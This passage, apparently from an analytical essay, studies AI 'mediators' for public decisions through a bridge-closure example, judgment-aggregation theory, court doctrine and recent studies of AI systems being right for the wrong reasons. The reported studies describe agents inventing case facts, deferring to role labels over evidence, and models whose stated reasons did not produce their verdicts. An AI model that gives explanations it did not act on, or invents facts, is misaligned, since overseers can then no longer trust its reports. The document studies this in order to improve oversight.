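Two procedures with the same verdict accuracy can make different errors, and the costs of those errors may differ. Alabert and Farré (2021), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the procedures by false positives and false negatives. For the bridge, a false positive would close it when it should stay open, and a false negative would keep it open when it should close. They assume no base rate. For false positives they take the worst case, in which one premise is true and the other false. With eleven members, the error rates are:

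| Accuracy | False negatives, premise-based | False positives, premise-based | False negatives, conclusion-based | False positives, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 43.2% | 18.6% | 83.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 15.0% | 7.2% | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 16.6% | 0.4% |

The conclusion-based procedure is strongly biased toward "no". At an accuracy of 0.7, it would keep open more than half the bridges that ought to close. Alabert and Farré prove that if a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, the premise-based procedure has the lower combined error rate for every odd panel size of three or more and every accuracy between 0.5 and 1.

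This result differs from the earlier example, in which the conclusion-based procedure was slightly ahead with three members, because the cases are weighted differently. Alabert and Farré give equal weight to the case where both premises are true and the case where only one is. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, at a base rate of 0.5, the case where both are true has half the weight of the case where only one is, and the case where both are false is also included. The conclusion-based procedure does better when only one premise is true and when both are false, so it gains from this weighting.

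The ranking can also reverse when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, as it might be in a criminal trial, the premise-based procedure is the best choice for eleven members only above an accuracy of about 0.64. Below that, Alabert and Farré's "path-based" rule can do better. It answers "yes" only if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q, so it is stricter than the premise-based procedure and more lenient than the conclusion-based one.

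*Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma* (Alabert, Farré and Montes, 2023) looks for the best rule among all reasonable ones, meaning those that treat the two premises alike and never turn a "yes" into a "no" because a member has come to accept a premise. If both errors are equally bad, the premise-based procedure is the best of these rules once accuracy exceeds two thirds, whatever the size of the panel.

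The conclusion-based procedure is never the best. For example, suppose that on a panel of three, two members accept both premises, P and Q, and one rejects both. Each premise wins by two votes to one, and the conclusion-based verdict is "yes". If instead one member accepts both premises, another accepts only P and the third accepts only Q, each premise still wins by two votes to one, but the verdict is "no". If members judge independently and are equally accurate, the two sets of votes are equally good evidence about P and Q, so a rule meant to find the truth should give the same verdict in both cases.

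When three members have an accuracy below about 0.65, the best rule oddly gives a "yes" verdict even if all three accept P and only one accepts Q. A town would struggle to justify closing a bridge on those votes. The rule is best only by Alabert and colleagues' chosen measure, which counts worst-case false positives and doesn't assess whether the premises are right.

Members may also do better if they have less to judge. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, consider a panel in which some members judge one premise and others, less accurately, judge both. The best method is again a vote on each premise, but a member whose accuracy is a gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). One specialist with an accuracy of 0.85 then narrowly outweighs two generalists with 0.7 each. The same weights could help an overseer combine an engineer's view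 of the deck with those of less expert members, though somebody would first have to estimate everyone's accuracy.

### How much weight the verdict should get

A group can give weight to both its members' votes on the premises and their votes on the verdict. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) studies a family of distance-based rules in which a number t sets how much the votes on the verdict count. At t = 0 the rule is the premise-based procedure, and at t = 1 the verdict counts as much as each premise. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes the conclusion-based procedure.

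The more weight the conclusion gets, the more accurate the members have to be. If both premises are true, a large group reaches the correct answer when its members' accuracy exceeds 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.618 at t = 1 and about 0.707 at the conclusion-based extreme. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the premises should carry more weight than the conclusion, except in small groups whose members barely do better than chance. A majority of such a group can easily endorse a false premise, so voting on the premises would make the group too often accept a false conclusion.

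The conclusion held up when Hartmann and colleagues penalized false positives more heavily. With eleven members, an accuracy of 0.7 and a base rate of 0.7, giving the verdict little weight was still best even when a correct decision earned one point, a wrong "no" earned nothing and a wrong "yes" lost a point. They also compared these rules with an ideal outside decision-maker who uses the members' accuracy and the base rate to calculate the most probable answer. In their example, the premise-based procedure came very close to this ideal without using either piece of information.

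If the outside decision-maker has to guess the members' accuracy, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. This result assumes that the members are unbiased and judge independently. Several runs of one model may be neither unbiased nor independent, so an overseer should be careful about applying the result to AI.

### When judgments are not independent

The calculations so far assume independence among the facts, among each judge's errors on different premises, and among the errors of different panel members. Relaxing each assumption has a different effect.

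Suppose five premises are either all true or all false, with an even chance of each. A single mediator with an accuracy of 0.8 still gets all five right 33% of the time, but its verdict accuracy drops from 96% to 66% because "yes" is now correct in half the cases and "no" is no longer usually right. Hartmann and colleagues tested correlated premises for a panel of seven and found that their advice mostly still held, though at an accuracy of 0.6 it helped to give the verdict about as much weight as each premise.

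A mediator's errors can also coincide. If it misreads an inspection report that covers both the deck and the detour, it may get both premises wrong. Suppose there are two premises and the mediator is 80% accurate on each. If its errors always coincide, it gets both premises right 80% of the time and the verdict right 90% of the time. If they never coincide, those figures fall to 60% and 80%. With five premises at the same accuracy, the chance of getting them all right could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. An overseer therefore cannot calculate this chance from the accuracy on each premise alone, and has to count the cases in which every premise was right.

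List shows that if every member of a panel is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures always agree. The conclusion-based procedure then needs an accuracy of only 0.5, rather than 0.707, to approach certainty as the panel grows.

Accuracy may also differ between true and false premises. If half of all premises are true, a mediator that judges 95% of true premises and 65% of false ones correctly still averages 80%, and still gets two premises right 64% of the time. But because it accepts too many premises, its verdict accuracy under an "and" rule is 78%, compared with 82% for a mediator that is 80% accurate on both kinds. A mediator with the 95% and 65% rates reversed rejects too many premises and scores 84%. Selecting mediators by their verdicts on such questions will therefore tend to favour the one that is reluctant to accept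 premises, though its average accuracy on premises is no higher.

Correlated errors between members undermine the jury theorem most. Suppose all eleven members rely on the same source for 30% of premises, and that source is right 70% of the time. On the other premises, they judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. The majority's accuracy on a premise then falls from 92.2% to 85.5%, and its chance of getting two premises right falls from 85.0% to 73.1%. Adding members cannot raise its accuracy on a premise above 91%.

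Researchers often model such a shared influence as an "opinion leader" whom members sometimes follow. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates that model into standard measures of correlation, so that researchers can apply results about one to the other. But an overseer may need more than a single correlation figure. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that panels with the same correlation between each pair of members can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right.

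A panel of AI models can lose most of the accuracy that majority voting is expected to add. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three classifiers, all built on one model, to identify speakers in city council meetings. Their accuracies are 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, but it was 87.7% accurate, one point above the best classifier.

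Bovens and Rabinowicz's proof still holds when members' errors are correlated, because it depends only on which members are right, not on how likely they are to be right. The premise-based procedure is therefore still at least as likely to reach the correct verdict for the right reasons, but its advantage can fall to zero. For example, eleven runs of a model that always agree are no more accurate than one run. With an accuracy of 0.7 and a base rate of 0.5, they would give the correct verdict on two premises 74.5% of the time and get both premises right 49% of the time, whether they voted on the premises or on the verdict.

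## How often AI systems are right for the wrong reasons

Several research teams have checked the reasons behind AI systems' correct answers. None of the systems they tested advised a group on a public decision. The closest were teams of AI agents that discussed a medical case and settled on one answer.

### Teams of medical AI agents

In a medical multi-agent system, several copies of a language model discuss a case, often in roles such as radiologist or surgeon, and in most designs another copy combines their views into a final answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, present MedAgentAudit, an audit that looks for where such discussions go wrong. They tested six architectures, or ways of organising the discussion, on 100 questions from each of six medical question sets, three with text only and three that used images such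 as scans and tissue slides. They ran each architecture with four language models per question set, for a total of 14,400 cases.

The team had GPT-5.2 list the errors in 720 earlier discussions, and two clinical experts sorted them into ten types of failure. An automated auditor built on Gemini-3-Flash then followed each discussion and judged at fixed steps whether a given failure had occurred. Medical experts checked a sample of its judgments. The last column below gives the auditor's F1 score against the experts' judgments. A score of 1 means the auditor caught every failure and raised no false alarms.

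| Failure | Share of audited cases | Auditor's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads or invents a fact about the case | 16.63% | 0.743 |
| An agent ignores the image or text it should use | 4.59% | 0.919 |
| The assigned roles do not fit the case | 22.71% | 0.974 |
| A "specialist" offers no specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 0.750 |
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | 0.872 |
| Agents leave conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% | 0.824 |
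| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 0.824 |
| The final step trusts a role or style over evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% | 0.788 |
| The final step merges incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 0.895 |
| The answer changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 0.865 |

The highest figure includes agents who repeated a correct diagnosis, so it is not an error rate. It does show that agreement among the agents is weak evidence. Because they rarely went back to the case, a unanimous team is closer to one opinion than to several. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. On the hardest set of text questions, GPT-5.2 alone answered 46% correctly, and the six architectures built on it scored between 46% and 50%.

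The final step, in which one agent writes the conclusion, often made things worse. In one case, two specialists rechecked a pelvic scan and kept their answer, but the agent writing the conclusion sided with the agent labelled "Radiology" without checking the scan. Authority bias appeared in 35% of first-round syntheses and 69% of third-round ones. Some of that rise probably reflects harder cases, because several architectures hold another round only when the agents still disagree.

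In the most instructive case for an overseer, an agent shown a picture of a tissue specimen first picked the correct option, but it mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and the picture for an operation in progress. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong option. A verdict-level check after the first step would have passed the answer, while a premise-level check could have caught the misreading before it spread. In another case, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent summarising their views attributed the inconsistency to terminology.

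The rate of factual errors varied widely by model and material. On text questions, the auditor found them in 1.11% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 13.64% with Qwen-3, a much smaller model. On images, the rate ranged from 8.35% with Gemini-3-Flash to 58.05% with Qwen-3VL. Gemini-3-Flash was also the auditor, so it may have missed some mistakes that it also makes.

The overall rate of 16.63% covers all audited cases, including those with wrong final answers. For some combinations of architecture and model, though, the published tables are enough to calculate a minimum rate for correct answers alone. One architecture running on Qwen-3VL answered 83 of 100 questions about scans correctly, and the auditor found a factual error in 63 of the 100 discussions. At most 17 of those 63 discussions ended in a wrong answer, so at least 46 of the 83 correct answers (55%) came from discussions with a factual error.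 With GPT-5.2 in the same architecture, the minimum is 4 of 94. The error may have been one agent's passing remark, so the answer did not necessarily depend on it.

The auditor was least accurate on factual claims. Its F1 score was 0.743 for misread or invented facts, compared with an average of 0.845 across the ten types of failure. Zhu and colleagues had three experts judge 20 steps that the auditor had flagged for a factual error and 20 that it had passed. A majority of the experts upheld 13 of the flags and found errors in 2 of the passed steps. Because the auditor passed about nine steps for every one it flagged, its misses may well outnumber its false alarms. If the sample is typical, about 16% of steps contained a factual error, compared with the 10% it flagged, and it caught fewer than half of those errors. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 40 steps.

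### Small language models

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) measured how often correct answers had flawed reasoning. The study covers 10,734 reasoning traces, the step-by-step explanations that models write as they work toward an answer, from three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B). The tasks were school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Between 50% and 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. Across individual tasks, the rate ranged from 44% (Mistral on mathematics) to 84% (Qwen on the multi-document questions).

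In one of Advani's examples, a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates the product as 12 instead of 16. The two errors cancel out, so the answer is correct.

Three larger language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. The threshold matters a great deal for short traces. With one wrong step and the rest correct, a four-step trace scores 0.75, which passes at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8, and a five-step trace scores 0.8, which passes at 0.8 but not at 0.9. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. The range of 50% to 69% applies only to that threshold, and a stricter one could raise it but not lower it.

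Averaging also gives every step equal weight. A ten-step answer with one disastrous step scores 0.9 and passes, while an answer with several slips in side remarks can fail. The figure therefore measures how common errors were in the reasoning, and only indirectly how often the answer rested on one. The judges agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they could all have missed the same errors.

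Giving the models a text with the relevant facts improved their reasoning. Asking them to criticise their own reasoning generally made it worse. Advani attributes this to the models' small size and does not assume that it would happen with larger ones.

### Stronger models

Stronger models have done much better on some tasks. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked six models whether definitions from an international standard were correct, and why. They used 4,618 genuine definitions and a falsified version of each, made by deleting a phrase or replacing words with similar ones. They read 200 explanations from each model, 50 for each combination of definition (genuine or falsified) and verdict (right or wrong).

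| Model | Genuine definitions accepted | Of these, wrong reasons | Falsified definitions rejected | Of these, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 0% | 96.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 16% | 96.2% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 16% | 89.6% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 20% | 63.0% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 20% | 92.1% | 4% |
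| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 2% | 94.4% | 0% |

With reasoning switched on, meaning that the model works through the problem at length before it answers, GPT-5.2 gave sound reasons for all 100 of the correct verdicts that the researchers read. A model that gave wrong reasons for up to about 3% of its correct verdicts could still produce this result by chance. Claude Opus 4.6, another reasoning model of the same period, gave wrong reasons for 20% of its correct acceptances and 12% of its correct rejections, so GPT-5.2's result does not hold for reasoning models in general.

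The two GPT-5.2 rows also show what checking only the verdict can miss. The versions with and without reasoning were almost equally accurate on falsified definitions. But the version without reasoning made 12% of its correct rejections for the wrong reasons. That is about 11.5% of all falsified definitions, three times the 3.8% on which its verdict was wrong.

Sound reasons did not guarantee a correct verdict either. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected two thirds of the genuine definitions, and in 62% of the sampled rejections its criticism was accurate but applied too strict a standard. Opus 4.6 tended to make the opposite error of accepting flawed definitions. For example, it accepted a definition of "demand paging", a way of managing computer memory, from which the researchers had deleted the words "to main storage". Its explanation stated that pages are loaded into main memory, supplying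 the missing fact without identifying the omission.

Harder problems give a similar picture. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, and 24 of these (16%) contained a reasoning error. Most of the errors did no harm:

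- eight occurred in an approach that the model abandoned or in a mistake that it later repaired;
- seven concerned side claims;
- seven were slips in calculation that left the requested answer unchanged;
- two undermined the argument for the answer.

By the strictest count, about 1% of correct answers were right for the wrong reasons. One of these two answers concerned whether adding a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "lowers", but its argument was about the amplitude, which also falls.

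These labels are uncertain. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The physicists and the AI models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. Everyone knew the correct answer, which could have made subtle errors easier to overlook. When Yeadon and colleagues had eight other AI models look for errors without the answer, the models flagged only about half of the 24 on average. Rates that depend on AI judges, like those for the medical teams and the small models, may therefore be too low as well as too high.

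Some cases that look like sound reasoning with a wrong verdict are correct, because the answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the key for the questions they kept. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traces 63% of the apparent model errors its experts audited to faults in the benchmarks.

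*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to find defects in the solutions that one model, Nemotron-3-super, gave to competition mathematics problems. Solutions with a correct answer had an average of 0.99 defects, including 0.17 that were fatal to the argument, while those with a wrong answer had 4.86, including 2.31 fatal ones. So at most 17% of the solutions with a correct answer had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several.

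Results for earlier models were far worse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which Mahdavi and colleagues manually reviewed solutions to 455 olympiad problems. When the final answer was correct, the whole solution was correct 14.3% of the time for o3-mini, 12.5% for o1 and 0% for three other models.

### Legal reasoning, issue by issue

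Court cases are closer to a mediator's task than physics problems are, because a judgment normally sets out the issues that decide the outcome. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. In one tree, an insurer must pay out on a death only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external, and whether it was external depends on what caused the death. A model reads the facts, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. It can earn 5 points for the correct order, 2 for raising the issues the court considered and 3 for deciding them as the court did.

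GPT-4.1, the best of twelve models, averaged 5.71 out of 10 over 300 test cases. Two groups of lawyers who graded the same 44 answers agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect). The AI grader used for the main results was more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a legal concept that only resembled the right one, so the true scores may be lower.

Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation between the issue scores and the correctness of the final order. When a model decided a sub-issue wrongly, it was much more likely to get the issue above it wrong too, and such mistakes did more damage than omitting a sub-issue. In this kind of case, a correct order is therefore real evidence of good reasoning, though not proof. An overseer cannot tell from the correlation what share of correct orders rested on a wrongly decided issue. Hard cases may also lower both the issue scores and the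 correctness of the order, which would produce a correlation even if one did not cause the other.

Issue-level grading can reveal differences in reasoning that a verdict-level check misses. In a case about a debtor who had paid off one creditor at the others' expense, Gemini 2.5 Flash and EXAONE-3.5 both concluded, as the court had, that the transaction was improper. Gemini went through all three legal conditions for that conclusion, while EXAONE mentioned only one. Both then got the final order wrong because of a mistake on a separate issue, so a verdict-level check would have rated them equally.

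The researchers also trained a small model to maximise its total score. Its orders and decisions on issues became more accurate, but it raised fewer issues, probably because a wrongly decided issue lowered the score more than an omitted one. A premise-level check of only the issues raised would have shown the gain in accuracy but not the omissions.

### Policy, forecasting and group decisions

Tests closer to a mediator's subject matter mostly score the verdict. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asks models to predict the effects of policies, which they did correctly 79.6% of the time. They scored 98.7% on a yes-or-no format, which inflates the overall figure, but 69.3% when they had to predict the direction of an effect, and below 40% on two counter-intuitive cases, gun-carrying laws and day-care fines. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) describes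 a broader test, in which people rate an AI's recommendation for fluency, coherence, practicality, fit with the evidence supplied and agreement with a human recommendation. None of these criteria covers whether the evidence is true.

The reasons a model gives for a forecast may not be the ones that produced it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes two ways to test this. One is to remove the articles that support a forecast and see whether the reasoning changes. The other is to plant a false article and see whether the model reports using it. Forecasters also tend to leave their intermediate steps implicit, and *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) points out that this makes errors hard to trace once the outcome is known.

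Explicit and accurate reasons may still not support the verdict. In an example from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to say whether any system would pass 90% on a coding test by June 2025. It answered yes, citing evidence that the best systems had reached about 85%, and a check of that premise would have found no error.

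In group decisions, the number of agents who state a fact can matter more than the fact itself. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that, in experiments on groups of AI agents, the model making the final decision gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. Similarly, Córdova and colleagues note that human groups discuss information everyone has more often than information only one member holds. A mediator that weighs facts by how often they are mentioned would reinforce this tendency.

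### Measured and predicted rates

The earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors and an accuracy of 0.8, predicted that at least one premise would be wrong in 22% of correct verdicts that depend on two premises and 66% of those that depend on five. The measured rates range from 0% on definitions, for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, to 100% on olympiad problems, for three of the older models. Several are close to the predicted figures, mostly by coincidence.

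The calculation was for yes-or-no verdicts, which are often correct despite a wrong premise. With two premises and a base rate of 0.5, the verdict is correct in exactly half of the cases with a wrong premise, however accurate the mediator is. With three premises, it is correct in three quarters of them. Exact answers are much less likely to be correct after an error. In the physics study, only 24 of the 107 solutions that contained an error (22%) reached the correct answer, nearly always because the error did not matter. A mediator that recommends whether to close a bridge could therefore be right for the wrong reasons more often than the physics results suggest, even if it judged each premise just as reliably.

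For the same reason, independent errors cannot explain why 44% to 63% of the small models' correct answers in mathematics had flawed reasoning. A wrong step that fed into the calculation would rarely lead to the right number. Probably, either many of the flawed steps had no effect on the answer, or the models did not get their answers from the steps they wrote down.

The terminology results contradict the calculation more directly. A definition is correct only if every part of it is, which is an "and" rule, so among correct verdicts, wrong reasons should occur only in rejections. For five of the six models, wrong reasons were instead more common in correct acceptances than in correct rejections, and the sixth model had none in either. The prediction assumes that the verdict follows from the stated reasons, and in these explanations it evidently often did not. So even under an "and" rule,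 confirming that a mediator's "yes" is correct does not confirm its account of the premises.

The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from at least 86% in the olympiad review to 16% in the physics study, but the tasks and the standards changed as well. Yeadon and colleagues, for instance, did not count a missing proof as an error. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the trend cannot simply be extended to them. Leading models can also differ widely, as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did on the same definitions. A more accurate mediator will get fewer premises wrong, but if its errors are independent, the same proportion of cases with a wrong premise will still end in a correct verdict. Measuring how often that happens with a particular mediator requires testing it on questions like those it will face.

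## Deciding whether a correct verdict is enough

An overseer who finds a wrong premise behind a correct verdict must decide whether to pass the recommendation. The mediator that called the unsafe deck safe gave the town the right decision about closure but an unreliable record of the bridge's condition, so whether to pass its recommendation depends on which the town needs. As with fidelity to a group's views, the overseer should choose the standard before seeing the results.

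### The case for requiring right reasons

People reuse premises in later decisions. Suppose each of the 100 towns in the earlier calculation keeps its mediator's finding about the deck on record. The finding is wrong in 20 towns, but in 10 of those the verdict is correct, so a check of the verdict alone would pass it. Every town then builds a new detour that can carry the traffic, so whether to close the bridge now depends only on the deck. If those 10 towns rely on the old finding, they will all decide wrongly, with five keeping an unsafe bridge open and five closing a sound one.

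This matters more when a finding is likely to be reused. A town that inspects its bridge every spring will soon replace a false finding, and an estimate of attendance at a one-day street fair may never be used again. An overseer can also limit the damage by marking which findings are unchecked. Reuse is therefore a good reason to check the premises that will enter a lasting record, but not to check every premise.

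Pettit favours premises because, he argues, citizens can contest a decision only through its stated grounds. List describes two related demands that people already make of individuals. A group should be able to justify its actions when challenged ("conversability"), and its judgments should be coherent across issues and over time ("integrity"). False grounds make a challenge harder because they direct objectors to the wrong point. If the town's only stated reason for keeping the bridge open were that the deck is safe, a resident could hire an engineer, disprove that claim and still be wrong that the bridge should close.

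People can challenge a verdict only if the reasons given for it are public and are the real ones. Nobody needs to have confirmed those reasons beforehand, since objectors can do some of the checking. But that is little help to people who cannot afford an engineer, and it fails if the published reasons did not produce the verdict, as seems to have happened with many of the models' explanations of software terms.

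A third argument is that a lucky method will fail when conditions change. List, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, says that a method tracks the truth of a claim if it accepts the claim whenever the claim is true and rejects it whenever the claim is false. By this definition, the program that always answers "no" does not track the truth, however often it is correct. A town that consults a mediator once can accept a lucky answer, but a county that plans to use the same mediator on forty bridges should treat each wrong premise as a warning.

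However, a wrong premise does not prove that the verdict was lucky. List imagines a space agency's board judging whether a shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. Experts may be good at detecting a fault but bad at locating it. Suppose that when one component is faulty, each expert has a 60% chance of reporting a risk but only a 30% chance of naming the right component, and the others who report a risk split their blame among several working components. On a large board, a majority will almost certainly report a risk but will not agree on which component is faulty, so a board that voted component by component would declare the shuttle safe.

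When people or systems recognise the overall answer more reliably than its causes, their verdict deserves more trust than their reasons. The models in the earlier section led to the opposite conclusion because in them members judge each premise separately and derive the verdict from those judgments. To know that a mediator's verdicts are more reliable than its reasons, an overseer would need a record of its past verdicts, checked against what happened.

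### The case for accepting a correct verdict

People can agree on what to do while disagreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such decisions "incompletely theorized agreements". He had judges in mind, but List extends the idea to collective decisions in general and makes it part of his "minimal liberal" account. On this account, a group should decide only on actions and policies, and its members' reasons should stay private. List contrasts it with a "comprehensive deliberative" account, on which the group should also decide its reasons together and defend them in public. He presents the two as extremes, with most real theories in between.

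The minimal liberal account gives three grounds for leaving reasons out of collective decisions. Reasons make no practical difference once enough people agree on the action, people may never agree on them, and stating them can cause offence. List's example is a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat, with one legislator motivated by science, another by religion and a third by income from tourism. A majority rejects each reason, so if the legislature voted on the reasons and derived its policy from the results, it would reject a policy that everybody supports. If it instead declared that it was protecting God's creation, it might alienate an atheist who would gladly have voted for protecting the habitat.

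A mediator that drafts group statements could do the same damage by adding a shared justification to an agreement that never had one. For such decisions, the overseer should probably worry more about an invented consensus on reasons than about a missing one.

This argument is mainly against making a group endorse reasons. It gives much weaker support for ignoring whether the factual reasons are true. The claim that the habitat attracts tourists is either true or false, and the legislator who relied on it might vote differently after learning that it is false, though the other two legislators would not. List thinks some factual questions, such as whether God exists, are too divisive for a group to settle, but the condition of a bridge deck is not one of them.

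*More votes, more irrationality* (2019) also defends voting on outcomes more generally, on pragmatist grounds, though it acknowledges that a significant body of scholarship favours voting on reasons. Cost is another argument against checking every premise. An engineer's inspection takes money and time, and a recommendation with ten premises may need ten such inquiries. If the town can undo a decision cheaply and will soon see whether it worked, the money is often better spent elsewhere.

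### True premises and justified premises

Requiring right reasons could mean requiring true premises, or only premises that the evidence supports. In *Judicial rulings with false factual premises*, Dei Vecchi examines the difference through Dmitri Karamazov, whom a court in Dostoevsky's novel convicts of killing his father, though he is innocent. Dei Vecchi argues that if the trial was flawless and the evidence sufficient, the ruling is fully justified despite its false premise. The conclusion follows from the law and the facts as found, and the evidence supports those facts, which is all anyone can ask of a judge.

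Other legal philosophers disagree. Eugenio Bulygin called such a ruling lawful but still a judicial error. Dei Vecchi replies that the judge made no mistake in reasoning, so the error, if there is one, must lie elsewhere. He borrows the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between a "false" verdict, which gets the facts wrong, and an "invalid" one, in which the fact-finder misjudged the evidence or the standard of proof, and a verdict can have either flaw without the other.

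An overseer should judge the mediator by whether the evidence supported its premises, and the record by whether those premises are true. Suppose the mediator called the deck safe because of a competent inspector's report, and the inspector had missed a crack. The mediator handled its evidence properly, so the overseer has little reason to trust it less, but the town should correct the false finding before anyone relies on it. If the mediator had ignored a report of the crack and the deck happened to be sound, the mediator would need attention even though the record was right.

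### How American courts choose

Courts face a similar choice when they review a decision, and the rule in American law depends on which body made it. An appeal court may uphold a lower court's correct result even if the reason given was wrong. In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a taxpayer had received shares as a dividend and then sold them. The Board of Tax Appeals held that he owed more tax because the dividend was taxable. The Supreme Court disagreed, since Congress had exempted such dividends, but found that he owed tax anyway because the shares had cost him nothing, which made the full sale price of $53,371.50 income.

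The justices treated it as settled that a court must affirm a correct decision even if the court below "gave a wrong reason". But because nobody had raised the new ground before the Board, they allowed Gowran to ask for a chance to prove further facts that might affect it.

Government agencies get less latitude under a rule from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had openly bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise the company. Other preferred shares would become stock in the new company, but the SEC ruled that the managers must give theirs up for what they had paid, plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

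The justices found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC then offered another ground, its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The majority accepted that the SEC had broad powers to deal with such abuses and might have justified its order by using them, but refused to uphold the order because the SEC had not relied on that ground when it acted.

The Supreme Court explained that when an appeal court can supply the correct legal ground for a lower court's decision, it would be wasteful to send the case back just for the lower court to reach the same result. But Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of judging what the public interest required, so no court could make that judgment for it. Appeal courts face the same limit when a lower court's decision depends on a fact that only a jury may find. In each case, the test is whether the reviewer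 has the authority to supply the missing reason. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated, which leaves agencies as the exception.

Justice Black, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough and warned that demands for detailed findings could trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". His complaint has some force, because the SEC ruled against the managers again and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in 1947. Requiring the right reasons had added four years without changing the outcome. The requirement can still matter in other cases, because an agency that has to find a lawful ground will not always find one.

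### Applying the courts' rule to a mediator

The courts' distinction separates two bridge reports that both reach the correct verdict with a false premise. In the first, the mediator reports that the deck is safe and the detour inadequate. Either finding would be enough to keep the bridge open, and the one about the detour is true, so the report still contains a sound basis for the verdict. In the second, the mediator reports that the deck is safe and the detour adequate. Its only ground for keeping the bridge open is that the deck is safe, which is false. To uphold that verdict, the overseer would have to rely on the detour being inadequate, which the mediator denied.

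An engineer authorised by the town to decide such questions could substitute the correct reason, as an appeal court would. An auditor with authority only to review should send the recommendation back. Sending it back takes far less time with an AI mediator than it did with the SEC, because a new report may take only minutes. But a mediator that can see its earlier verdict may just write a better-sounding reason for it, so a fresh run without that verdict is more informative.

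This suggests a standard between the other two, that the verdict be correct and rest on at least one sufficient ground that the mediator gave and that is true. For the 100 towns, the three standards give these results:

| Standard | Towns that pass |
|---|---|
| The verdict is correct | 82 |
| The verdict is correct and a true ground in the report is enough to support it | 80 |
| The verdict and every premise are correct | 64 |

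The middle standard rejects only two more recommendations than the most lenient one. It also takes little work to apply to a "no" under an "and" rule, because the overseer can stop after confirming that the mediator rightly rejected one premise. But 16 of the 80 reports that pass contain a false finding, so the standard does not protect a town that will reuse them.

### When a mistake is harmless

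Courts also let some verdicts stand after finding a mistake in how they were reached. Under the rule for federal criminal appeals, judges must disregard any error that "does not affect substantial rights". In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court applied this "harmless error" rule to a missing premise. Ellis Neder, a property developer, had left more than $5 million off his tax returns. To convict him, the jury had to find that his false statements were material, meaning capable of influencing the tax authorities. The trial judge wrongly told the jury not to consider whether they were.

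The justices upheld the tax convictions. Neder had never argued that the unreported millions were immaterial, and the evidence that they mattered was overwhelming, so it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that the jury would have reached the same verdict. A new trial would have revisited other questions that the first jury had already decided properly.

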